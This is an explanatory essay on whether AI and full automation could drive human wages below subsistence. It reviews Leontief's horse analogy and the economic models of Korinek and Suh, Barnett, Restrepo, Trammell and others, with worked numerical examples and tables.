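# Will AI push human wages below subsistence?

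## The wage question and Leontief's comparison with horses

Most people live mainly on wages, and economists have argued for two centuries about whether machines threaten them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has sharpened the argument because some companies building it aim to make systems that can do any work a person can. If they succeed, would pay fall below what a person needs to live on, and could other income make up the loss? The best-known case for worry predates modern AI. Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, compared workers with the horses that tractors replaced.

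### Wages, shares and welfare

In a competitive market, the wage equals the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more unit of labour. If a bakery could earn another $150 a day, after paying for flour, by hiring a tenth baker, the owner would gain by hiring at a wage of $120. Rival bakeries could gain in the same way, so they compete for bakers and push the wage up. Each extra baker adds less than the one before because they all share the same ovens, so hiring stops when the newest baker brings in exactly the wage.

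That process does not depend on what a baker needs. The subsistence wage is the lowest wage that buys the food and other goods a person needs to stay alive, and the market wage can be above or below it. Work that adds $2 a day has some value to an employer, but nobody can live on $2 a day where a day's food costs $5.

The labour share, the fraction of total income that workers receive as wages, can fall while wages rise. Suppose 100 workers produce 1,000 units of goods and receive 600 of them, a share of 60 percent and a wage of 6 units each. If output grows to 4,000 units and the same workers receive 1,200, their share halves to 30 percent while their wage doubles to 12.

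Wages alone do not determine welfare, since people can live well on little or no wage if they have other income. Some income comes from capital, which is produced equipment, such as computers, robots and factories, that investment can increase. Some comes from fixed factors, which are inputs, such as land or minerals, whose supply investment cannot increase. People may also receive transfers, which are income that the state or a charity gives without asking for work or the use of property in exchange. When a new technology cuts wages without cutting output, other inputs earn what labour loses, so people's welfare depends heavily on who owns those inputs. The hardest case would be full automation, when machines can do every task that people do for pay, including physical work.

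### Oats and tractors

Leontief made his name with input-output analysis, which traces what each industry buys from all the others. According to one account, he used the horse comparison as early as 1966. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, an article based on testimony to Congress, Leontief (1979) used it to criticize a common statistic, output per worker. He divided a constant harvest by the shrinking number of horses on American farms. By this measure, horses became more "productive" every year until they disappeared, while their value to farmers fell. Output per worker is an average, so it can rise while the marginal product, which governs pay, falls.

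Leontief brought the argument to a wider readership in *The Distribution of Work and Income* (1982), published in Scientific American that September. In passages reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he wrote that machines had long replaced muscle and were now taking over the functions of the nervous system, in offices as well as factories. He imagined humanity back in the Garden of Eden, with every good available and no work to do. Without work there would be no wages, so everyone would "starve in Paradise" until somebody devised a new way to distribute income.

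Leontief compared wages to a horse's oats in 1983, in a newsletter article that April and in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*. The chapter, which the website Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, gives the reasoning more fully. Leontief argued that steam power had raised wages because people had to guide the machinery, which took more and more skill, but that computers take over this work. A worker who accepts lower pay can delay replacement, just as a farmer who cut the oats ration could have put off buying a tractor. The delay is temporary because tractors keep improving and the ration can be cut only so far.

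Suppose ploughing a field costs $10 with a horse, including $6 for feed, and $12 with a tractor, whose cost falls by $1 a year. The tractor becomes cheaper after three years. Halving the horse's feed lowers its cost to $7, which delays the switch until after six years. The farmer can't keep cutting the feed for long, because the horse would starve. For people the floor is subsistence, and Leontief thought that real wages had even less room to fall than horses' rations did.

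Evidence from American farms supports him. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to keep, and horses also became much cheaper to buy. The fall in horse prices only marginally affected how quickly farmers adopted tractors. The cost of human labour mattered more. Real wages rose substantially only in the 1940s, and more expensive farmhands made farming with horses less attractive.

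### Two centuries of working horses

For a long time, new machinery increased the demand for horses. A horse towing a canal barge could move about fifty times the weight it could pull in a cart, and cheap transport meant there were far more goods to move. Railways then replaced horses on some long routes. Twenty-nine horse-drawn coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one was left by 1833. But horses were still needed to carry passengers and freight the last few miles from the stations, and the number working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's 2015 essay *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* The steam engine replaced horses in one task but complemented them in related tasks by making those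 tasks more valuable.

The internal combustion engine ended this, though slowly. The first petrol tractors were huge and could plough but not work between rows of growing crops. In 1915 a tractor maker's booklet assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs, and this seemed right for another generation. The Farmall, a general-purpose tractor that could work between rows, came out in 1924, but even in 1940 most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor.

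Published counts of the decline differ. Commonweal, a magazine, gives about 20 million horses in 1915 and 4.5 million in 1959, and Farmer Mac's *Pasture Prime* also puts the peak near 20 million. The official farm census has a steadier series. USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products* reports more than 25 million horses and mules on farms in 1920, and USDA's *Horses and Mules* gives 11.6 million in 1945, 7.6 million in 1950, 4.1 million in 1954 and just under 3 million in 1959. The census total fell about 88 percent in four decades. The sources probably differ because some leave out mules and others include animals kept off farms. On any of these counts, the number had fallen by at least three-quarters by 1960.

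### What Leontief feared, and what followed

Leontief expected the competitive forces that had raised both wages and labour's share of income to start lowering them. He also saw unemployment rising from one business cycle to the next. When his 1982 article appeared, the American unemployment rate had just passed 10 percent, and it stayed above that level until June 1983. The upward trend then ended. As Conversable Economist points out, the rate fell to 5.5 percent or lower in several later periods, while inequality of pay grew. Median real earnings did not collapse either, though by 2025 they were only slightly above their 1979 level. Leontief's own detailed forecast was milder than his metaphors, as he and Duchin concluded in a 1986 input-output study that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000.

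This record counts against his timing. It is weaker evidence against the comparison itself, because an observer in 1900 could have pointed to an even longer run of failed warnings about horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee make the point with a joke about a "lump of equine labor fallacy," a play on "lump of labour," economists' phrase for the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Someone who argued in 1900 that horses would keep finding work because the amount of work is not fixed would have had the evidence on their side, but would have been wrong within a few decades.

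Leontief also did not think that lower wages had to make people poorer. He gave the example of a prosperous Iowa farm family that had worked 75 or 80 hours a week fifty years earlier, when most of its income was in effect wages. By 1982 it worked far fewer hours and perhaps earned less in wages, but it lived much better because it owned the machinery and received the income from it. Conversable Economist objects that mechanisation had meanwhile pushed roughly nine in ten of the neighbours out of farming. For people who did not own the machinery, Leontief proposed shorter working hours and transfers. Horses could not ask for either, but he remarked that if they had been able to vote, Congress could have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the military budget.

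### Why people might fare better

Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics blogger, argued in 2025 that the comparison fails for three reasons. The first is that AI is a less perfect substitute for people than engines were for horses. Perfect substitutes can replace each other at the same rate in every use. He thinks engines and horses came close to this, because an engine did the work of a hundred horses whether it was hauling or ploughing. An AI system might match a thousand programmers but only two economists, and it would then make sense to use the AI for programming and leave some of the economics to people. Even workers with and without college degrees are imperfect substitutes. Estimates of their elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers swap one input for another when relative pay changes, are just under 2, compared with infinity for perfect substitutes.

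Tabarrok concedes that this protects less than it seems to. Specialisation raises the quantity a worker produces, but AI may make those products so plentiful that their price falls faster than the quantity grows. His picture of the horse is also doubtful. A horse could find its own food, steer itself and breed its replacement, and for decades it could do field work that tractors could not. Engines still replaced horses, because factories could build more engines for any job in which an engine was even slightly better. The supply of AI workers is even more elastic. Raising and training a person takes about twenty years and perhaps $300,000, whereas a company can start another copy of an AI system in minutes and can keep adding copies for as long as investors keep building computers. Comparative advantage, meaning a relative edge in some task, keeps a person employed only if the task pays enough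 to support them.

Tabarrok also says that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital, such as tractors. Farmers still earn a living although food has become cheap, because each of them grows much more of it. A large increase in AI labour would raise the return on equipment, so investors would build more of it, and human workers would share in the benefit. How far this would restore wages depends partly on returns to scale, meaning how much output grows when labour and capital grow in the same proportion. Returns are constant if output grows in that proportion too, and decreasing if it grows by less. The possibility of decreasing returns matters in the writer Matthew Barnett's case for wages below subsistence.

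But horses did gain from technology for a long time, including from canals and railway stations. They stopped gaining when investors could earn more from equipment that needed no horse. Investors could come to face the same choice about people. If tools with a human operator improve by 1 or 2 percent a year while fully automatic systems improve by 10 percent, capital will move towards the automatic systems, leaving operators with less equipment and a lower marginal product. Tabarrok's argument depends on the two rates not diverging like that, and nobody knows whether they will.

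His remaining point is that humans own the AIs and will spend the proceeds, partly on things that people make. He appeals to Baumol's cost disease, in which spending shifts towards whatever is hardest to automate as automation makes other goods cheap. Google saves its users a great deal of work, and they spend the savings on restaurants and healthcare. This is a real difference from horses, which bought nothing. Still, Brynjolfsson and McAfee note that engines, not horses, met the enormous growth in human demand for transport in the twentieth century. Unlimited wants help workers only where people do the work of satisfying them. The two authors expect some wants of that kind to last, such as the company of a bartender or the encouragement of a coach, but they doubt that these would employ everyone. Households that own no capital also have to live on what the owners choose to buy from them.

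Tabarrok would worry most if robots improved quickly while machine intelligence stalled. Fairly expensive robots with human-like ability would then take people's jobs without the surge in invention and income that he counts on to raise wages.

### Albrecht's supply chains

In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) uses Leontief's own method, input-output accounting, to argue against the comparison with horses. The method can trace any purchase back through its suppliers and add up the human labour at each stage. A cup of coffee contains the work of the barista, the roaster, the trucker, the farmer and the people who built the truck. Albrecht takes the horse outcome to mean that demand for human labour falls to zero, so that no spending pays for human work at any stage of production. AI can cut the labour in one product after another without producing that result, because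 customers who save money spend it elsewhere.

American consumers have so far shifted their spending from goods to services since 1929, and services pay out more of their revenue to workers. Industries that buy the most software have a labour share of 67 percent, against 55 percent for those that buy the least. Albrecht also cites experiments on exclusivity. Learning that others could not have the same artwork raised the value buyers put on it by 44 percent if a human had made it and by 21 percent if an AI had. For a lower bound, he supposes that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy and that human labour accounts for 30 percent of spending on the rest. Labour's share of the economy would then be 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent. He adds that a smaller share of a much larger economy may still mean more demand for labour.

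The argument's weak point is that it uses zero as the threshold. Demand for horses never fell to zero either, and about three million remained on farms in 1959. Subsistence depends on whether a wage covers a person's keep, which a 4.5 percent labour share doesn't tell us. If labour's share fell to that level from around 60 percent today, the economy would have to grow about thirteenfold to keep the average wage the same, which it might do. Albrecht also takes seriously an objection from the economist Philip Trammell, who expects AI to keep inventing products that compete with human ones for each dollar. Original Coca-Cola once had half the soda market and now has less than a fifth because its drinkers had more to choose from, though they never turned against it.

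*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano 2025) gives three conditions under which AI would replace workers as machines replaced horses. AI must be able to finish tasks without human involvement, there must be more computing power than well-defined problems to use it on, and new problems must cost too much to define. If all three hold, computing power becomes free, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and the income goes to the owners of the scarce problems. Radiology has not met the first condition. Software beat radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017, yet radiologists' pay was at a record in 2025 because liability and the variety of real cases meant a person was still needed. If defining new problems stays cheap enough, wages in Garicano's model stay above zero, but they could still fall below subsistence.

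The case of horses shows that no economic law keeps a worker's product above the worker's upkeep, but it gives no reason to think that human wages will fall below subsistence. Tractors made feed cheaper but did little to reduce the cost of stabling or the farmer's time, whereas AI could make most of what people need cheaper and so lower the wage they need to subsist. Whether wages would stay above that level depends on how many human tasks machines become able to do and how fast capital grows in the meantime. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh include both factors in their model of the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work humans can.

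## Korinek and Suh's case that full automation makes wages collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat human work as many small tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning how much computation each one takes. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. As computing power grows, that level rises, and so does Φ (phi), the share of all tasks that machines can do. Full automation means that Φ equals 1. Korinek and Suh model two cases. If there is a hardest task that a human brain can do, Φ reaches 1 on a definite date. If people can always move on to harder tasks, Φ approaches 1 without reaching it.

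In the model, one unit of capital produces as much as one worker on any task that machines can do, so the two are perfect substitutes. But different tasks complement each other. A hospital that can read ten times as many scans gains little unless somebody also treats the patients. In the main numerical example, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, so if a task's cost relative to other tasks rises by 10 percent, its relative use falls by only about 5 percent. Every worker finds a job, so any loss to labour comes through lower pay.

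### Why wages rise and then fall

While labour is scarce, firms keep people on the tasks that only people can do and spread capital evenly over the rest. With K units of capital and L workers, each machine task gets K/Φ units of capital and each human task gets L/(1−Φ) workers. When σ is 0.5, output is

Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L]

where A is a level of productivity common to all tasks. The wage exceeds the return on capital as long as a human task has fewer workers than a machine task has units of capital. That is the same as saying that capital per worker is above Φ/(1−Φ). This threshold climbs steeply. It is 1 unit of capital per worker when machines can do half of all tasks, 4 units at 80 percent and 9 units at 90 percent.

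Once capital per worker falls below the threshold, the human-only tasks no longer occupy all workers, so some people work on tasks that machines do equally well. An employer will pay no more for a worker on those tasks than for a unit of capital. The wage and the return on capital then both equal A, and output is A × (K + L).

Automating one more task has two opposing effects on wages. Firms can use plentiful capital where scarce labour was holding them back, and the extra output makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But displaced workers crowd into those tasks, which lowers what each worker adds. The number of workers per human task rises by 2 percent when machines go from 50 to 51 percent of tasks, but by 11 percent when they go from 90 to 91 percent. Eventually the effect of crowding outweighs the gains from automation, and wages fall.

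Korinek and Suh start their example with A = 0.5, K = 4.6, L = 1 and Φ = 0.608, which gives workers about 66 percent of income. The table below applies their formulas to other levels of automation, with capital fixed at 4.6.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Return per unit of capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 40% | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.02 | 91% |
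| 60.8% (start) | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 0.30 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 22% |
| 82.1% and above | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18% |

The wage peaks when machines can do about 58 percent of tasks. The example starts slightly past that peak, so without new capital any further automation lowers wages immediately. As the share of automated tasks rises from 61 to 82 percent, output grows by almost a third, while the wage falls about 64 percent, from 1.40 to 0.50. The income of capital owners triples because they receive the whole gain in output as well as what labour loses. The collapse is complete at 82 percent, when nearly a fifth of tasks still need a person.

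The collapse can also be sudden. In another example, with ten units of capital per worker and σ at 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then soon drop by about 85 percent.

A 64 percent fall is a collapse, but in a rich country it would not take most wages below subsistence. Someone on $60,000 a year would have the buying power of about $21,000, a poor living but far more than the cost of food. The same cut would leave someone earning $3 a day with $1.07, which might not pay for a day's meals. After the fall, the wage in the basic model stays at A, however many machines investors build.

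### The race with investment

In practice, capital would grow beyond 4.6, because automation raises the return on capital and people respond by building more machines. That can make labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh work out how fast automation can go before it outruns investment, in the case where harder human tasks never run out. In the long run, capital can grow at a rate of (A − ρ − δ)/η. Here ρ is the 4 percent a year by which households discount the future, and δ is the 10 percent of capital that wears out each year. η measures how strongly households prefer steady consumption, and equals 2. This gives a growth rate of 18 percent a year.

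If machines take over more than 18 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, investment can't keep up and the wage falls to A. If they take over less than 9 percent, faster automation makes wages grow faster, at twice the rate of automation. Wages grow fastest at exactly 9 percent. Between the two limits they still grow, but more slowly than output, so the labour share shrinks towards zero while pay rises without end. (The paper's formal proposition puts the labour share at one in this range, which must be a slip, since it contradicts the growth rates given beside it.)

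These limits are only as reliable as the value of A. The model sets A at 0.5, so a machine in a fully automated economy earns back its cost in two years, which is why the economy grows at 18 percent. With A at 0.3, the limits would be 4 and 8 percent.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. Under business as usual, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages nearly keep pace. In two of the other scenarios, full automation arrives after 20 years or after 5, in line with predictions by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In the 20-year scenario, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. In the 5-year scenario, they collapse after about three years.

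In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation still leaves people a long tail of tasks, perhaps because law or custom reserves them. Leontief's horses had no such tasks to return to. Wages collapse about as quickly as in the 5-year version, but investors keep adding capital, and around year 9 there is enough of it to make labour scarce again, so wages start to recover. During the first few years, people would have trouble telling whether the collapse was permanent.

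### Land, research and reserved jobs

Wages end up lower if production also needs a fixed factor such as land or minerals. More machines then have to share the same land, so the return on capital falls as capital grows. Investors stop adding capital when the return only just covers their impatience and the wear on the machines, ρ + δ = 0.14. Since the wage equals the return on capital once labour is no longer scarce, it also falls towards 0.14, a tenth of the 1.40 in the main example.

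Wages collapse even if harder human tasks never run out. Korinek and Suh assume that the fixed factor receives a tenth of income and that automation proceeds at the business-as-usual pace. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labour loses its scarcity after 25. The owners of the fixed factor keep their tenth, and the owners of capital collect almost everything else.

The last part of the fall would be slow, though. If a tenth of income goes to the fixed factor, the formulas imply that a tenfold increase in both capital and labour lowers the wage by only about a fifth. Matthew Barnett's argument for wages below subsistence relies on the same mechanism.

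Automating research would push wages up, because it would raise A, which has been constant so far, and the wage floor rises with A. In a simplified version of the model, growth becomes explosive once the share of research tasks that machines can do exceeds (1−Φ)(1−θ), where θ measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders new discoveries. If machines can do 90 percent of production tasks and θ is zero, automating slightly more than a tenth of research is enough. Output and the pay of production workers then go to infinity within a finite time, which can't literally happen. Korinek and Suh expect fixed factors to hold back both production and research eventually, but they don't model the two forces together, so the paper leaves open which would be stronger.

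A society could also reserve some jobs for people even though machines could do them. The paper's examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would let automation run freely for 14 years and then slow it down. Wages would then keep rising instead of collapsing. The lost output would be small at first but would eventually be almost everything the economy could have produced, so allowing full automation instead would leave a great deal more to redistribute.

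If workers differ in skill, wages collapse for one group at a time. Once machines can do a worker's hardest task, that worker earns A, while the rest benefit from the extra capital. If human skill has no upper limit, a shrinking minority can earn more and more while almost everyone else's pay falls to A.

A shortage of computers can also delay the fall in wages. If a sudden advance makes many tasks automatable, people keep doing them until firms have enough computers to take over. Wages fall as the computers arrive, then rise again once all of those tasks are automated and further investment makes the remaining workers more productive.

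### How low is the floor?

The level at which wages settle is the least secure number in the argument. Philip Trammell calls the calculation behind it misguided. As he describes it, the calculation starts from a production function that fits today's economy and has two free parameters, one for how easily capital replaces labour and one for the share of each. It then raises the first to perfect substitution and holds the second fixed. Trammell objects that one could equally hold the difference between the two parameters fixed, and wages would then settle at a different level. He reports that he discussed this with Korinek and confirmed that nothing in particular justifies holding the second fixed.

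The current version of the paper keeps σ at 0.5 throughout instead of taking that limit. Capital and labour become perfect substitutes because machines become able to do every task. But the paper implicitly makes a similar choice by assuming that one unit of capital does exactly the work of one person. Suppose instead that a worker does as much as 5.4 units of capital, that machines can so far do 40 percent of tasks, and that A is 0.216. Output, the wage and the return on capital all start at the same values as in the original example, but full automation lowers the wage only to 1.17, a fall of about a sixth.

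Suppose instead that a worker does the same work as 0.15 units of capital, machines can already do 80 percent of tasks, and A is 0.866. The starting point is the same as before, but the wage falls to 0.13. The person earning $60,000 would then earn about $5,600, which is close to subsistence even in a rich country. Wages end up below their starting level in every variant of this kind, so the model still produces a fall despite Trammell's objection. But the objection does mean that we can't determine from present-day data on output and pay whether the fall would be mild or ruinous.

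Korinek has since endorsed a version of the objection. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek accept that automation raises wages at first. They also stress that speeding it up could later lower them. But whether it does, they write, "depends on precisely how the transition to full automation unfolds," because the data do not reveal the productivity terms that set the final wage.

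The survey leaves open what happens to wages in general. Under almost any standard assumptions, machines that can replace labour throughout production bring much faster growth and a labour share that falls towards zero. Wages could rise or fall, because workers receive a shrinking share of a rapidly growing output. If capital and labour are the only inputs and still complement each other even slightly, wages rise quickly. If they are perfect substitutes, wages stagnate unless technology makes workers more productive. If production also needs natural resources, perfect substitution drives wages towards zero when new technology improves only the machines. But natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today, and Trammell and Korinek see no appreciable rise in that share.

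Korinek and Suh also quantify the risk that investors will move capital from workers' tools to fully automatic systems, which could lower wages even if no resource is scarce. When capital earns a third of income in the part of the economy that still employs people, wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the automatic systems do.

### Scenarios to 2030

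Korinek's latest model covers a much shorter period and stops well before full automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) follows the American economy to the start of 2030. Korinek and his four co-authors wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, but say the views are their own. Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia. He also currently heads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, according to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026).

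In the model, AI can take over tasks only in cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers. Displaced workers take time to find jobs elsewhere, so this model includes unemployment. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios.

On the extreme path, AI performs about half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best result rose from 2.5 percent in Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), which introduced the measure, to 41.3 percent in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Freelance projects are a small and unusual part of cognitive work, and firms may be slow to use what AI can do, so the index does not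 show that the economy is on the extreme path.

On that path, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Wages are 11.5 percent lower than without AI in cognitive occupations and about 34 percent higher in all others, and the average wage is 9.7 percent higher. But nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed, and total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. The entire gain in GDP goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher.

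Cognitive pay doesn't fall further partly because wages adjust slowly and employers lay people off instead. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive workers would keep their jobs but earn 42 percent less than they would without AI.

The average wage also depends on investment, as it did in the 2024 model. Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital rises 3 percent when its rental price rises 1 percent. If it rose only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent below the no-AI path, and if capital were unlimited at the old price, the average wage would be 30 percent above that path. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Construction workers and electricians do well in the model because AI makes their labour scarcer but can't do their jobs, and full automation would end that advantage.

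## Barnett's case for wages below subsistence, and the case against it

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall lowest when production also needs a fixed factor such as land. Barnett (2025) makes that kind of scarcity central to his argument in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. His definition of AGI covers physical tasks and any new tasks that arise.

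### From a flood of workers to a shortage of land

Barnett counts AGIs as labour, although the computers they run on are capital. An AGI that can do any job adds as much to output as another worker would, and its owner collects the pay. As more AGIs start work, each worker, human or artificial, has less equipment and adds less to output.

An illustration with invented numbers gives a sense of scale. Suppose that output is

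Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

where L is effective labour (people plus AGIs), K is all other equipment, W is a fixed amount of land and A is the level of technology. The exponents are the shares of income that labour, equipment and land earn. If L grows 1,000-fold while everything else stays the same, the wage falls by 94 percent. Someone on $60,000 a year would then earn about $3,800.

Barnett thinks AGIs could at first multiply faster than equipment. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take an enormous building effort and years of permits. But his case doesn't depend on this stage. AGIs would also build equipment and do research, and he thinks new technology could plausibly hold wages up, or raise them, for many years.

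He does not expect that to last, because he thinks innovation has physical limits. If productivity grew by 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. As inventions run out, owners can keep adding AGIs and equipment but not land or energy, so returns to scale are decreasing and wages fall. Before the Industrial Revolution, growing populations on limited farmland kept most people near subsistence for the same reason.

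In that older economy, when wages fell below what people needed to live, some workers died and the shortage of labour pushed wages back up. AGIs would remove this correction, because owners would keep adding them as long as each one earned more than its running cost, and pay for the same work would fall to that cost. A person eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day, which is as much energy as 2.3 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an AGI that did a person's work on that much energy would cost less than 25 cents a day, plus the wear on its hardware.

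Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. He chose these odds by judgement rather than from a model, allowing for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AGIs with management and government. The 2125 forecast is hard to derive from the argument about physical limits, because the 30,000-year calculation shows only that innovation must slow down eventually. Barnett says we are still far from those limits. Growth would have to be extraordinarily fast for them to matter by 2125.

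### Wages, rent and food

Now suppose that equipment in the illustration grows 1,000-fold along with effective labour, still with no new technology. Output grows about 500-fold. The wage halves, because 1,000 times as many workers share 500 times as much output. Rent per acre rises about 500-fold, because land still earns a tenth of all income and there is no more of it than before. The wage measured in land therefore falls 1,000-fold. If total income starts at 100 and people do all the work at first, the money goes to these groups:

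| Income of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 60 | 30 |
| Owners of AGIs | 0 | 30,040 |
| Owners of other equipment | 30 | 15,040 |
| Landowners | 10 | 5,010 |

Most people in rich countries could survive on half their present wage if prices stayed the same. But growing food takes land, and rents could rise. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 a year and eats the produce of half an acre, which rents for $100 a year. After the expansion, the worker earns $20,000 and the half acre rents for $50,000. A general improvement in technology (a higher A) wouldn't help, because it would raise rents in the same proportion as wages.

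Farmers would respond to such rents by using less land and more labour and equipment. If they could do this as easily as the rest of the economy does in the illustration, and land made up a fifth of the cost of food, the wage would buy about a quarter as much food as before. That would be hard but survivable for most workers in rich countries. Land-saving technology would weaken the argument further. If feeding one person took a twentieth of an acre, the rent on that land would be $5,000, a quarter of the new wage. Indoor farming might achieve this, but it uses a lot of energy, which AGIs need too.

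### Comparative advantage

A common reply is that comparative advantage means people will always have work. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other output to do it than anyone else would. Even someone who is worse than an AI at everything has a comparative advantage in something.

Noah Smith gives an example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay he published on his blog Noahpinion in March 2024 and reposted in 2026. With a given amount of computing power, an AI can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour. It still makes sense to leave the medical work to the human, because using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

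But the price of computing power limits the doctor's pay. The AI does five times as much doctoring as she does, so a fifth of its computing power could replace her, and that fifth is worth $400 in engineering. If computing power became so plentiful that all of the AI's computing power earned only $10 an hour in any use, replacing her would cost $2 an hour, and nobody would pay her more than that. She would still gain from trade, since $2 is better than nothing. As Barnett argues, comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade but not a wage a person can live on.

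Smith expects computing power to become more valuable instead, because a richer society finds more uses for it. His critics often miss that he thinks comparative advantage protects people only if the number of AIs is limited by something people don't need, such as chips. If AI owners can turn ever more land and energy into computing power, they may outbid people for both. He therefore favours some legal limit on the resources that data centres can take.

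Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, explains in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) why people and AIs would not simply specialise in different goods. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, which doesn't. If people did all the farming and AIs did everything else, other goods would multiply while the harvest stayed the same. Food would get more expensive until it became profitable to use AIs on farms too. In a very large AI economy, AIs therefore end up producing everything essential, and a human farmer can charge no more than what it costs to have an AI do the same work.

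This result depends on having enough computing power. *We Won't be Missed* assumes that the supply grows without limit, while *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers what happens if it is limited. If replacing people in some essential physical task takes more computing power than will ever be available, people keep doing part of that work indefinitely.

### Restrepo's no-AGI zone

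Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group gain from AGI. In his model, people and computers can both do any task, but each task takes a different amount of computing power. Once AGI has taken over all bottleneck work, a worker whose tasks computers can also do earns the value of the computing power that would replace them:

wage = value of one unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker

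If replacing an electrician for an hour takes 50 units of computing power, and each unit would add 40 cents to output elsewhere, the electrician earns $20 an hour. That wage stays the same however much computing power the economy adds, so the labour share of income falls towards zero and almost all income goes to the owners of computing power. Jobs that AI never takes over pay less than this calculation gives, because owners leave a job to people only when people do it more cheaply.

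In an extension of the model, computers also do scientific research, and the formulas imply that this raises wages, as in Korinek and Suh's model. This resembles the hopeful period in Barnett's account, except that Restrepo sets no physical limit on discovery.

His proof that total wages can't fall uses an imaginary no-AGI zone. Suppose workers earned an average of $100 a day before AGI and only $60 afterwards. An entrepreneur could take ten workers with a representative mix of skills to a place without AGI and have them produce as people did before AGI. With constant returns to scale, they would make $1,000 a day there, while the rest of the economy would lose only the $600 they had been adding. Since no such gain goes unused in a competitive economy, the average wage can't stay at $60.

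The proof covers only the average wage. As in Korinek and Suh's model, pay for a particular skill can still drop once AI learns the last task that only people with that skill could do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar risk for work whose results are hard to measure. Such work earns a premium for now, but a breakthrough in measurement would lower its pay towards the cost of computing.

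The guaranteed wage is also lower than it sounds, because the proof compares wages under AGI with wages in an economy that has no computing power. An average wage above that level could still be below today's. In *Discussion*, their official comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the gains to workers "much less assured" and point out that it is unclear whether workers would benefit from moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

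### Trammell's table

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, posted in February 2025, Trammell works out which assumptions make wages fall when capital becomes plentiful but technology that makes workers more productive does not improve. Whether wages fall depends on returns to scale and on how closely capital substitutes for labour.

| Returns to scale | Capital can replace labour but still complements it a little | Capital and labour are perfect substitutes |
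|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Unclear | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Unclear |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

If capital (K) rises from 1 unit to 100 while labour (L) stays at 1, the effect on the wage depends heavily on how the two combine to produce output. If output is (√K + √L)², which has constant returns and slight complementarity, the wage rises from 2 to 11. If output is K + L, the wage stays at 1. If output is √(K + L), which combines perfect substitution with decreasing returns, the wage falls by 86 percent.

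Barnett's long-run forecast depends on that last combination, and he commented under the post that its conditions almost exactly matched his own. Trammell thinks returns are roughly constant near present conditions, because natural resources earn only a small share of income. If land's share in the earlier illustration were 5 percent instead of 10, the thousandfold expansion would lower the wage by 29 percent instead of half. But an economy a thousand times larger would be far from present conditions. The illustration also assumes that land's share stays constant, and if AGIs can't easily do without land, that share will grow as land becomes scarce.

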